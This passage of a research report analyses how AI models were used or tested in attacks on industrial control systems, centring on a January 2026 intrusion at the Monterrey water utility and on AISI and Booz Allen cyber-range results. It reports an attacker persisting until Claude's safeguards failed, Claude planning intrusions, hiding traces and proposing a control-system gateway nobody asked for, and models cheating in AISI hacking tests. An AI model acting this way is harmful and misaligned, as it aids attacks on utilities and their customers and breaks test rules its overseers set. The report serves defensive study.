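Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, has found more direct signs that CyberAv3ngers uses AI. In October 2026 its researchers discovered that servers the group had probably used held the settings for a program that gives access to several AI models through one interface. They also saw traffic between the group's likely infrastructure and servers hosting Anthropic's Claude model. IntelFusions notes that the researchers had not confirmed any specific misuse.

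Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, adds that Recorded Future has not independently linked these servers to the refrigeration attacks or established whether the attackers used AI. The researchers therefore have evidence of a group that has access to AI and has attacked controllers, but no session in which it used AI to attack a controller. The evidence of AI use is much more direct for the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility.

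The same company tracks ARTEX, an open-source agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself. On 19 November, the company counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX, about twice as many as on 21 October. The count does not show whether any of these servers were used in attacks or had any link to control systems, but it suggests that people who want an AI to carry out an intrusion no longer have to build an agent first.

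| Activity | Attribution | Reported physical effect | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of Rockwell and other PLCs, from April 2026 | Iranian-affiliated hackers, according to US agencies | Altered programs, loss of view and control | Not established |
| Israeli food plant, May 2026 | Cyber Isnaad Front, according to Profero | Destroyed compressors, spoiled food | Inferred from the speed of the attack |
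| US water systems, July 2026 | Iran suspected | Pressure loss, flooding | Not established |
| Siemens S7 controllers, August 2026 | None | None reported | AI-written scripts, according to US agencies |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | IRGC unit, according to France | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires | Not established |

### Whether AI or exposure did the work

These events may mean that AI has enabled people to attack specialist equipment that they could not have attacked before. The August advisory supports this, as does a test by the security company Claroty. Sabin reports that Claroty used AI to recreate six months of its own research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6.

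That figure probably overstates what an attacker would gain. Claroty's staff already knew what there was to find, so they could recognise a correct answer. The company had also disclosed flaws in Danfoss products in August, and a model that could read the disclosure would have had much less research to do. Still, even if an attacker needed a hundred times as long as Claroty's test, the research would take about 47 hours, roughly one working week instead of six months.

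The other reading is that exposed equipment explains the attacks and AI added little. In 2023, hackers were already using default passwords to stop pumps at exposed sites. TwoNet disrupted the decoy it attacked within about a day of getting in. The July attackers mostly locked operators out of controllers, which requires no knowledge of water treatment. Unit 42 found commercial software and no previously unknown flaws.

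Motive may explain the increase in attacks better than exposure or AI does. Iran was at war with the United States in 2026. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the growth in industrial hacking than AI was, and that the hackers were showing less restraint. Markus Mueller of Nozomi, which re-created the Triton attack, had seen more probing of exposed equipment but found it hard to tell how much of it involved AI.

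The second reading is clearly better supported for the July water attacks. The methods were simple, the controllers were exposed, and a group with a fleet of servers and a reason to attack does not need AI to change passwords at a hundred sites. The first reading is more plausible for the refrigeration attacks. The attackers had to learn how to make unfamiliar equipment damage itself or its contents, and Claroty's test suggests that AI can shorten this kind of research. But a state-backed group with several months and some technical manuals could also have learned this without AI.

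The claim that AI has brought in more attackers is the least supported part of the first reading. The known suspects are mostly established groups linked to Iran, which had years of experience or government support. If AI were mainly making attacks easier for newcomers, one would expect people without that background to carry out more attacks that damage machinery. TwoNet's attack shows that such people try, but it hit only a decoy and damaged nothing. Some of the unidentified attackers, including those behind the Siemens scripts, may also be newcomers.

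The two readings are partly compatible, because the number of controllers a group can attack is the number exposed multiplied by the share it knows how to attack. Suppose 1,000 controllers are exposed, split equally among ten manufacturers. A group that knows one manufacturer's equipment can attack 100 of them. If it uses AI to learn the other nine manufacturers' equipment, it can attack all 1,000. If owners then take 900 offline, spread evenly across the manufacturers, the group can again attack only 100, and a group without AI that knows one manufacturer's equipment can attack ten.

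In this example AI makes a tenfold difference at either level of exposure, but none if no controller is exposed. The July wave was closer to that of a group that already knew the equipment. By then CyberAv3ngers had spent months adding one kind of industrial equipment after another to its servers. A model that could explain all of them in an afternoon would have saved the group some of that time, but it would not have let the group reach any more water systems.

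## The intrusion at the Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, in northern Mexico. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. It found a gateway to the utility's control systems, although nobody had asked it to look for one, but its attempts to log in failed. Investigators usually have to guess from a script's style or an attack's speed whether AI took part. In this case they had much better evidence, because they could read the attacker's scripts and conversations with Claude.

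### What the attacker left in the open

The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, came across the campaign while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Material from the attacks, including long conversations with Claude, was publicly accessible. Gambit says the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments and Mexico City's civil registry, and that the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

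Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in control systems, to help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered artifacts, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Neither company knows who the attacker was, though the attacker consistently used Spanish. Gambit doubted that a foreign government was involved, and Dragos found no link to any group it tracks.

Some of the alleged victims deny being breached. The electoral institute said it found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. The water utility did not comment. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its findings. Dragos also worked from the recovered material, so its analysis helps check Gambit's interpretation but does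 not add separate evidence.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, and OpenAI also banned accounts the attacker had used. The companies' responses are strong evidence that somebody used the models for hacking, but they don't establish how much the attacker took from each victim.

### How the person and the two models divided the work

The person set the goals and chose the victims. Claude planned the intrusions, wrote the tools, ran them and revised them when they failed. According to Gambit, Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks. Its largest program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules for tasks such as exploring networks, collecting passwords and searching databases. All the modules used publicly known techniques.

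OpenAI's GPT models mainly processed the data that came back and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. Gambit says that when Claude got stuck, the attacker also asked ChatGPT how to move through a network and how likely the activity was to be discovered. OpenAI said that its tools had refused attempts to break its rules. Both accounts could be partly right if the models refused openly malicious questions but processed files without recognising that they were stolen.

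Dragos calls the operation AI-assisted. By this report's definitions it was AI-executed but not autonomous, because Claude carried out most of the technical steps while a person directed it. Gambit describes thousands of reports that listed for the operator the next internal targets to attack and the passwords to use, so a person was still reading the results and making at least some of the decisions.

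Few attackers were delegating this much to AI at the time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used a model to move between computers inside a victim's network. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the true share may differ.

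### From the office network to a login page

The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January. Claude may have helped with the break-in, since SC Media credits it with identifying 20 security flaws that the attacker used across the campaign, but it is unclear how much it contributed.

The attacker told Claude to gather information throughout the office network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which is software that passes data between control systems and office computers and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude recognised what the gateway was for, rated it valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* confirms that the attacker had not specifically asked Claude to look for control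 systems.

Anyone who mapped the office network could have found the gateway, and someone who didn't know the product could have looked up its name. The attacker presumably also knew that a water utility has pumps, but someone looking for personal data might well have ignored one unfamiliar server among many. Claude did examine it, and had enough general knowledge to recognize what it connected to.

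The next step was to get from the office network into the control systems. The gateway required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated attempts. Both failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bids as exposed at the utility.

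The utility's choice of password therefore seems to have stopped the attack. Many of the Polish wind and solar farms and the American water utilities described earlier had never changed their factory passwords, and the same attempts might have succeeded there. So the failure at Monterrey is weak evidence about the model's limits.

Dragos found no sign that the attacker entered the control network. The artifacts came from the attacker's side, so they might not show a later entry, but one is unlikely because the attacker lost interest in the gateway.

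### What a successful login would have left to do

With the right password, the attacker could have viewed the utility's equipment and perhaps sent commands to it, depending on how staff had set up the gateway. The names and readings on the screen would have supplied some of the missing reconnaissance. The attacker would still have had to work out which pumps mattered, how much water the system stored and what staff could do by hand.

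The attack ended before it required process knowledge or tailoring to the utility's equipment, and nobody tried to execute an attack on the process. The case therefore gives no evidence on whether Claude could have done these things. This gap matters less if the attacker's aim is only to switch off whatever the page allowed, which would have taken much less process knowledge and tailoring than deliberately damaging a pump or a pipeline.

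The attacker may not have wanted to do either. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that the attacker was "trying to compromise every government identity they possibly could". An attacker with that goal might have copied some data from the gateway and left.

### How much time the models saved

Dragos gives both times that it could read from the recovered files and comparisons with work done by hand. Only the former are measurements.

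| Reported time | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker's entry into the office network | Recovered files |
| Claude turned a basic program for controlling hacked computers into a professional one within two days | Recovered files |
| Tools that would traditionally take days or weeks took hours | Dragos' estimate, without a measured human comparison |
| Mapping a network and choosing targets by hand takes "considerably longer" | Dragos' judgement, without a figure |

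The estimate of the time saved on the tools depends on what a person would have done instead. At 200 lines a day, a programmer would need 85 working days, or about four months, to write 17,000 lines. A human attacker would probably not have written them, because all the techniques were public. A competent hacker could have downloaded existing tools for much of the work and adapted them, perhaps in a few days. The saving could therefore be anything from days to months, and "days or weeks" is a reasonable guess.

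Earlier attacks are only loosely comparable to the reconnaissance at Monterrey. In Ukraine in 2022, Sandworm may have taken 38 days to get from the office network to the computer that controlled the substations. Claude found the gateway in hours. But Sandworm, unlike Claude, got in, and it may have had no reason to hurry.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on how people had misused Claude, describes other attacks that moved at similar speeds. In one, criminals who had stolen one developer's access token gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic judges that the campaigns it describes would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is also an estimate, since no team without AI attempted the same break-ins.

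The measured times matter to defenders even without a human baseline. A utility that reviews its office network's logs once a week would not have noticed the intruder before Claude found the gateway.

### Dragos' two conclusions

Dragos concludes that AI makes control systems more visible to intruders already in an office network, and that current models provide no new capabilities specific to control systems. The download page for its full study, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, seems to contradict the second conclusion: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." A model that gives attackers knowledge they lacked has surely given them a new capability.

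The conclusions are compatible if "new" means new to the world. An experienced control-system hacker could have done everything Claude did at Monterrey, but this attacker may not have been able to. A capability that is new to the world could make the worst attacks worse, whereas one that is new only to certain attackers increases the number of people who attempt attacks.

Dragos points out that far more hackers attack office networks than control systems. Suppose 1,000 intruders get into utilities' office networks in a year. If 2% of them notice the control systems and try to get in, and one attempt in 20 succeeds, there is one break-in. If AI prompts 40% to try and the success rate stays the same, there are 20 break-ins, all using techniques that specialists have already seen.

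The example assumes that intruders follow the model's suggestion. Many want data or money and have no reason to control a pump, and the Monterrey attacker gave up after two rounds of guessing. Extortionists might be more persistent, because a utility that can't deliver water is under more pressure to pay. The attacker may also have known more about control systems than is evident from the files, since an intruder who never gets past the login page has little chance to show it.

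The second conclusion has weaker support than the first. Claude never reached a controller, so the intrusion could not have revealed a new control-system capability even if the model had one. Dragos says it also based this conclusion on its other investigations, but these can show only what attackers have done so far. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues (see the first section), agents connected to a controller often worked out on their own which stored values affected the process. That ability is not new to the world either, but it goes well beyond recognising a gateway.

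Dragos sells monitoring for control networks, so it has a commercial interest in its advice. It argues that defences which only keep intruders out will become less effective as models improve, and that companies also need to detect intruders inside. That may be right, but at Monterrey the defences kept the intruder out of the control network. Dragos advertises the case as "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", which overstates a series of failed logins from the office network. But it doesn't seem to be only trying to alarm customers, since it also says that public discussion has exaggerated the danger and that it does not currently see AI carrying out attacks on control systems by itself.

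Other evidence fits both conclusions. Anthropic's September report found that operators often relied on the model to understand the victim's systems, and that no case depended on an entirely novel technique. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of Nozomi says attackers once might have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. Claude did that reading for the attackers at Monterrey. The attackers behind the Siemens scripts of August 2026 likewise used AI to turn public information into tools.

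### What the safeguards and the companies did

Claude at first warned the attacker about signs of malicious intent and objected to instructions to hide traces of the work. Anthropic said that the attacker kept trying until the safeguards failed, and that Claude still refused some requests after the campaign had begun. The refusals presumably slowed the attacker, but the campaign lasted at least a month.

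Claude recognised critical infrastructure at the water utility but did not stop, and it recommended the gateway as a target because of the gateway's importance. The same finding would be useful to a utility that had hired someone to test its defences, so a model can't easily tell from the task alone whether it should help. How much protection refusals offer in general depends on what other obstacles an attacker faces.

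Anthropic banned the accounts. It also said that it uses examples of such misuse to improve Claude, and that its Opus 4.6 model included probes that can disrupt misuse. According to Guru and colleagues, by June 2026 its most capable models had safeguards that block prohibited activity, such as mass data theft, as it happens. Security professionals could apply to a verification programme to keep using the models for work that resembles an attack.

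These measures did not end the misuse. Anthropic's September report describes hacking operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026. All of them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Some attackers used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Banning accounts is less effective in these cases because the accounts belong to the customers.

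### How much skill the attacker needed

It is unclear how skilled the attacker was. They carelessly left conversations about the crime where strangers could read them, but they knew enough about intrusions to ask for the traces to be removed. Experiments at RAND, a US research institute, help show how much a model can make up for missing skill.

The first experiment, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of its human participants access to leading models of 2025 and compared how well the two halves completed three full attack sequences on practice systems. The models made little measurable difference. Even with eight hours, nearly everyone failed the harder sequences, with or without AI.

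In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and act on the results. The agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

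The second experiment did not recruit any novices, although the title mentions them. The researchers wrote instructions that a novice could have written and inferred that a novice would get the same result. This inference is plausible for their challenges, which were undefended practice systems with known weaknesses. In one case, a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target.

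Results from a competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. The best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The teams chose whether to use agents, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a less skilled team may not notice when an agent has gone wrong, and in a real intrusion there is no researcher to confirm that the task is solvable.

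Anthropic's data on banned accounts suggest that skill made only a modest difference to how dangerous an attacker was. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of the attacker's risk score, which means skill accounts for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in risk. The figure is only a rough guide, because Claude graded skill from the attackers' instructions and the score measures risk rather than success.

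The Monterrey attacker probably needed more skill than RAND's second experiment implies. In late February 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as one of its latest models, so much of the campaign probably ran on older ones. The attacker also had to get past the models' safeguards, decide which of their many suggestions to follow and sustain a campaign against about a dozen organisations. This required persistence and some experience of hacking office networks, but no training in control systems. An attacker with newer models might need less hacking experience to get as far as the gateway's login page.

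## AI agents in simulated power and water plants

At Monterrey, Claude could not get past a password and so never reached any equipment. In a simulated plant, researchers can let an agent continue past that point without endangering anyone and repeat the attack to measure how often it succeeds.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built several cyber ranges, isolated test networks that imitate a real target. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on a power plant's control software. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. An agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the control system.

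### What an agent gets at the start

The agent starts with access to the network, as if someone had already broken in. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from July 2026, explains that experts build weaknesses into each range and arrange them in a chain. The agent therefore always has a route to the goal, whereas a real intruder may spend weeks in a network with no usable connection to the plant.

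AISI also limits each run to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up for The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The agent has a computer with standard hacking tools, and its software condenses the record of earlier work so that a long run can continue.

The limit matters because Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that AISI tested in April 2026, kept getting further in The Last Ones as it used more tokens, up to the full 100 million. AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. AISI put the cost of a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two older models. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could pay for much longer runs, so failing within the budget is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

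Cooling Tower has no security staff or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm elsewhere. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether a model that succeeds could attack a well-defended system. This gap in the test is serious for a large grid company but matters less for a small water utility where nobody reads the logs.

### From failure in April to three completions in May

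AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder, it stalled in the IT network and never reached the control systems. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking control systems.

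AISI then received a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

With only 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The improvement since April is also uncertain. If AISI gave the earlier version ten attempts too, and the two versions were equally good, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from the newer one. The better result on The Last Ones makes a real improvement more likely. Either way, the May result showed that a model could get from the office network through to the end of the control-system part without human help, which the April result had not shown.

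### How fast the institute thinks hacking ability is growing

AISI also estimates how quickly models are getting better at hacking in general, using a separate set of tasks that doesn't include Cooling Tower. Each task tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. A model's "time horizon" is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

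In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

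The estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out any single model from before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, and software engineering results from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months. The bigger problem is that the tasks are becoming too easy for the models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with older ones. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

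These figures are a guide to how well a model could gain access to a control system and do some of the reconnaissance for an attack, because the tasks resemble that work. They are of little use for judging process knowledge, because a model can become much better at finding software flaws without learning how long a particular turbine can run without cooling.

### Later models and a better-defended network

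The 3 in 10 result from May is probably a minimum for current models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 rated it modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking tasks, and Anthropic later found in its own tests that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5. No AISI post published between June and late October 2026 announces a new Cooling Tower result in its title.

AISI has meanwhile built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far. Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates the office network of a commercial research company, so it has no plant to attack. Unlike Cooling Tower, it has no route that AISI planted for the agent to find, and its security is stronger.

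OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for the model, so the five hours in the first title was not typical. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

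The IT systems that stopped Mythos Preview in April would probably not stop the two Astra models. But Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had software to detect attacks on individual computers, but no person or AI responded to the alarms. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one Windows protection. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A security team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra in a typical run, but nobody knows whether it would have.

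Irregular's tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggest that such a team would have a reasonable chance. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded in 52% of the tests of avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed against targets with the full set of protections.

These are all closed models, which their developers can monitor and withdraw. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Across all its tests, AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match the May version of Mythos Preview between September and December 2026. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight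 models will repeat such an unusually large jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, could attack small and weakly defended company networks once it had access, which is roughly the task in The Last Ones.

### Three hours on a model water treatment plant

In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried to speed up adversary emulation by giving the work to Claude Sonnet 4. Adversary emulation is a defensive exercise in which a security team re-enacts a particular attacker's methods on a test system, improves the defences and runs the attack again. Claude's target was a model of a water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA.

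Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took Claude three hours instead of multiple weeks. If "multiple weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, Claude was 40 times as fast as a person. Only the three-hour figure seems to come from the experiment, since Anthropic mentions no human team that was timed on the same reconstruction.

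Before the three hours began, people had also built the plant and written a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act. This scaffold turned plain-language instructions into long chains of actions, partly by giving Claude ready-made tools for common steps. If it took four weeks, or 160 hours, to write, the first reconstruction would take 163 hours in all, compared with 120 by hand. After two reconstructions, the totals would be 166 and 240. The scaffold therefore saves time for a team that re-enacts many attacks, as defenders do, and for an attacker who intends to use the same tools on many plants, but it might save none for someone planning a single attack.

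Re-enactment also leaves out much of what made Stuxnet and Triton slow. The team already knows which attack it wants and has a plant to run it on. The comparison therefore measures how quickly a model can assemble known techniques on a system its operators understand, not how quickly it could design an attack on a plant that neither it nor its user has seen.

Claude did improvise once. When an unreliable ready-made tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method. A simple script would have stopped there, as the one at the Polish wind and solar farms seems to have done when it failed on a device. But Claude was solving a Windows problem, and Anthropic doesn't report what the attack did to the plant's water. The experiment is good evidence that agents can speed up the computing side of an attack, but it provides no evidence either way about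 process knowledge. Sonnet 4 is now an old model, so a newer one would probably need less than the three hours.

### A testbed that varies the conditions

Both sets of results depend on more than the model. The token budget and the absence of defenders may have mattered as much as the choice of model in Cooling Tower, and the ready-made tools may have mattered as much at PNNL. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for finding out how much such conditions affect results in power systems and other operational technology.

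The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways of using the testbed. In one, called "configuration transfer", researchers change one or more components, such as the model's instructions, its tools or the system it is attacking, and measure the effect. For the PNNL experiment, this would mean repeating the reconstruction without the ready-made tools. If it then took three days, most of the time saved in the original experiment would have come from the work of the people who wrote the tools.

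In "limit discovery", researchers make a scenario harder until the model fails. With the invented water tank from the first section, they might start with an exposed controller, then add a password, a float switch and finally an operator who checks the tank every hour. A utility could learn which protection stops the agent, which a single success rate wouldn't show.

Stormbreaker is meant for utilities, equipment makers and laboratories, and can test defensive uses of AI as well as attacks. The testbed offers a better test method, but its announcement contains no results.

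### Network skill or process knowledge

The agent that completed Cooling Tower must have had some ability with control systems, because it finished the control-system steps as well as the IT ones. It is unclear how much process knowledge this took, because AISI's posts from April and May don't explain what the last steps involved or how the simulation calculated the plant's physical response. An agent might be able to send a valid command to a simulated cooling system after reading the controller's manual, but it would need to understand the process to predict how soon the plant would overheat and which protection would act first.

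The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is more informative on this point because success required a sustained harmful condition in the process. Its 31% success rate is close to the 3 in 10 for Cooling Tower, but Zhou's agents started with a connection to the controller, while AISI's agent had to reach it through a network. Neither experiment is a good basis for estimating the chance of completing a whole attack on a real plant.

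Researchers still have good reasons to use simulated plants. *ICS-SimLab* (2025), a paper on software for building them, notes that experiments on a working control system are impractical and sometimes hazardous. It also notes that existing simulations often cover only a limited selection of systems. An agent that does well on one simulated plant may have been tested on little of the variety found in real ones.

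Errors in a simulation can make an attack look more or less harmful than it would be in a real plant. If a programmer simulates a water tank but forgets its float switch, an agent that keeps the pump on will make the simulated tank overflow, but not the real one. If the programmer forgets that an old pipe downstream can't withstand a sudden change in pressure, the simulation will miss the worst damage. Tests on physical equipment, such as those described in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), remove some of this doubt.

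Agents may also succeed in ways that a test's designers didn't intend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study took shortcuts or broke explicit rules in hacking tasks. AISI's May post doesn't suggest that this happened in Cooling Tower. If it did, the result's relevance to real attacks would depend on the shortcut. One that relied on a quirk of the test software would be useless against a plant, but one that exploited an ordinary weakness would be useful to a real attacker, who isn't bound by the test's rules.

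### What 3 in 10 means for an attacker

In a simulator, an attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 66% after three attempts, 83% after five and 97% after ten. The first success takes 3.3 attempts on average, which would cost about $280 at the $85 per run that AISI gave for the older Opus models.

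The attempts may not be independent, though. A model that lacks knowledge it needs will tend to fail at the same place every time, so further attempts will help much less than these figures suggest.

A failed attempt on a real plant can have consequences. Industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, as Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, points out, so even an unsuccessful attack may disrupt the plant. This may alert the owner. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure there is a probability d that the owner discovers the intruder and shuts them out. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

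P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 30%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0%, as in a simulator | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

The value of d varies widely between plants. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders went undetected after their first failure but were discovered after their second. At a small utility without security staff, d may be closer to 10%, and an attacker could retry almost as freely as in a simulator. It also depends on what the agent is doing when it fails. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already carry out reconnaissance without necessarily setting off alerts. Operators are more likely to notice failed commands to a pump or a turbine.

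A hacktivist who only wants publicity might be content with an agent that crashes a controller by mistake, even though the run would count as a failure in a test like Cooling Tower.

An attacker can also practise on a copy of the plant and then use only an attack that worked there. Stuxnet's makers reportedly did this with real centrifuges. Practice helps more when the copy closely matches the plant. If half of the attacks that work on the copy also work on the plant, even unlimited practice raises the chance of succeeding at the first attempt only from 30% to 50%. The attacker also still needs reconnaissance to learn enough about the plant to build the copy. AISI's agent had no copy to practise on, so it had to learn about the plant during the attempt itself.

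A success rate of 3 in 10 is high for an attacker who doesn't care which plant is hit, because they can try each plant once and move on. If 100 plants were as vulnerable as Cooling Tower, one attempt at each would succeed at about 30 on average. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because few real networks have a complete chain of weaknesses leading to the controllers. But even at 3%, 100 attempts would succeed at three plants on average, and the model would cost about $8,500 at the price of an Opus run.

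## Tests on physical equipment and of attack planning

A simulated plant contains only the parts its programmers thought of, so researchers also test AI agents on real machines. In October 2026 Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, reported such tests in an isolated OT laboratory. According to Townsend, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

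Real equipment moved in Booz Allen's laboratory, so a programmer's mistake in a simulation can't explain the result. In earlier experiments, Zhou and colleagues used real PLCs but simulated the plants the PLCs controlled, and AISI's Cooling Tower only imitated a power plant.

### What the 16 minutes include

The models started from a compromised perimeter and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The perimeter is the outer edge of a network, where devices such as firewalls and remote-access servers connect to the internet. The 16 minutes do not include the initial break-in.

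Accounts differ on what the 16 minutes cover. Townsend's figure includes only the time taken to reach the control network, while Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, also includes the manipulation of equipment. Townsend's narrower version is safer to use, though the difference is small if the equipment moved within minutes of the models reaching the network.

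In Ukraine in 2022, Sandworm may have taken 38 days to get from its victim's office network to the computer that controlled the substations. Sixteen minutes is about 3,400 times as fast, but the comparison favors the models because a laboratory network is probably much smaller than a grid company's. Even if Sandworm had moved that fast, its 117-day operation would have been only about a third shorter.

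The speed matters more to a network's defenders. Booz Allen's *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed* describes a simulation in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from an alert to the incident commander's approval. If a team that slow received an alert as soon as the models started, the models would still have almost half an hour on the control network before the team could act.

How much harm an intruder can do in half an hour depends on the process. The hypothetical water tank in the first section takes four hours to overflow, so staff would still have about three and a half hours to switch off the pump. An intruder who reached a grid company's breakers could cut off customers before the commander had approved anything.

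The headline figures don't show how hard the tests were. If Booz Allen ran each scenario once, and all eight were equally difficult, eight successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. The test conditions matter more than the number of successes. Starting an unprotected motor, with good tools and nobody watching, is much easier than getting past a safety device while a security team tries to remove the model from the system. An earlier Booz Allen test on an office network gives some idea of how much the tools alone can affect the results.

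### Eighteen models on an office network

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued one command at a time, without ready-made tools. The target was a company network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions.

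The index is the average of two scores:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through seven stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to administrator control of the whole network. Each model attempted the attack both with and without a stolen password. The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software without the source code.

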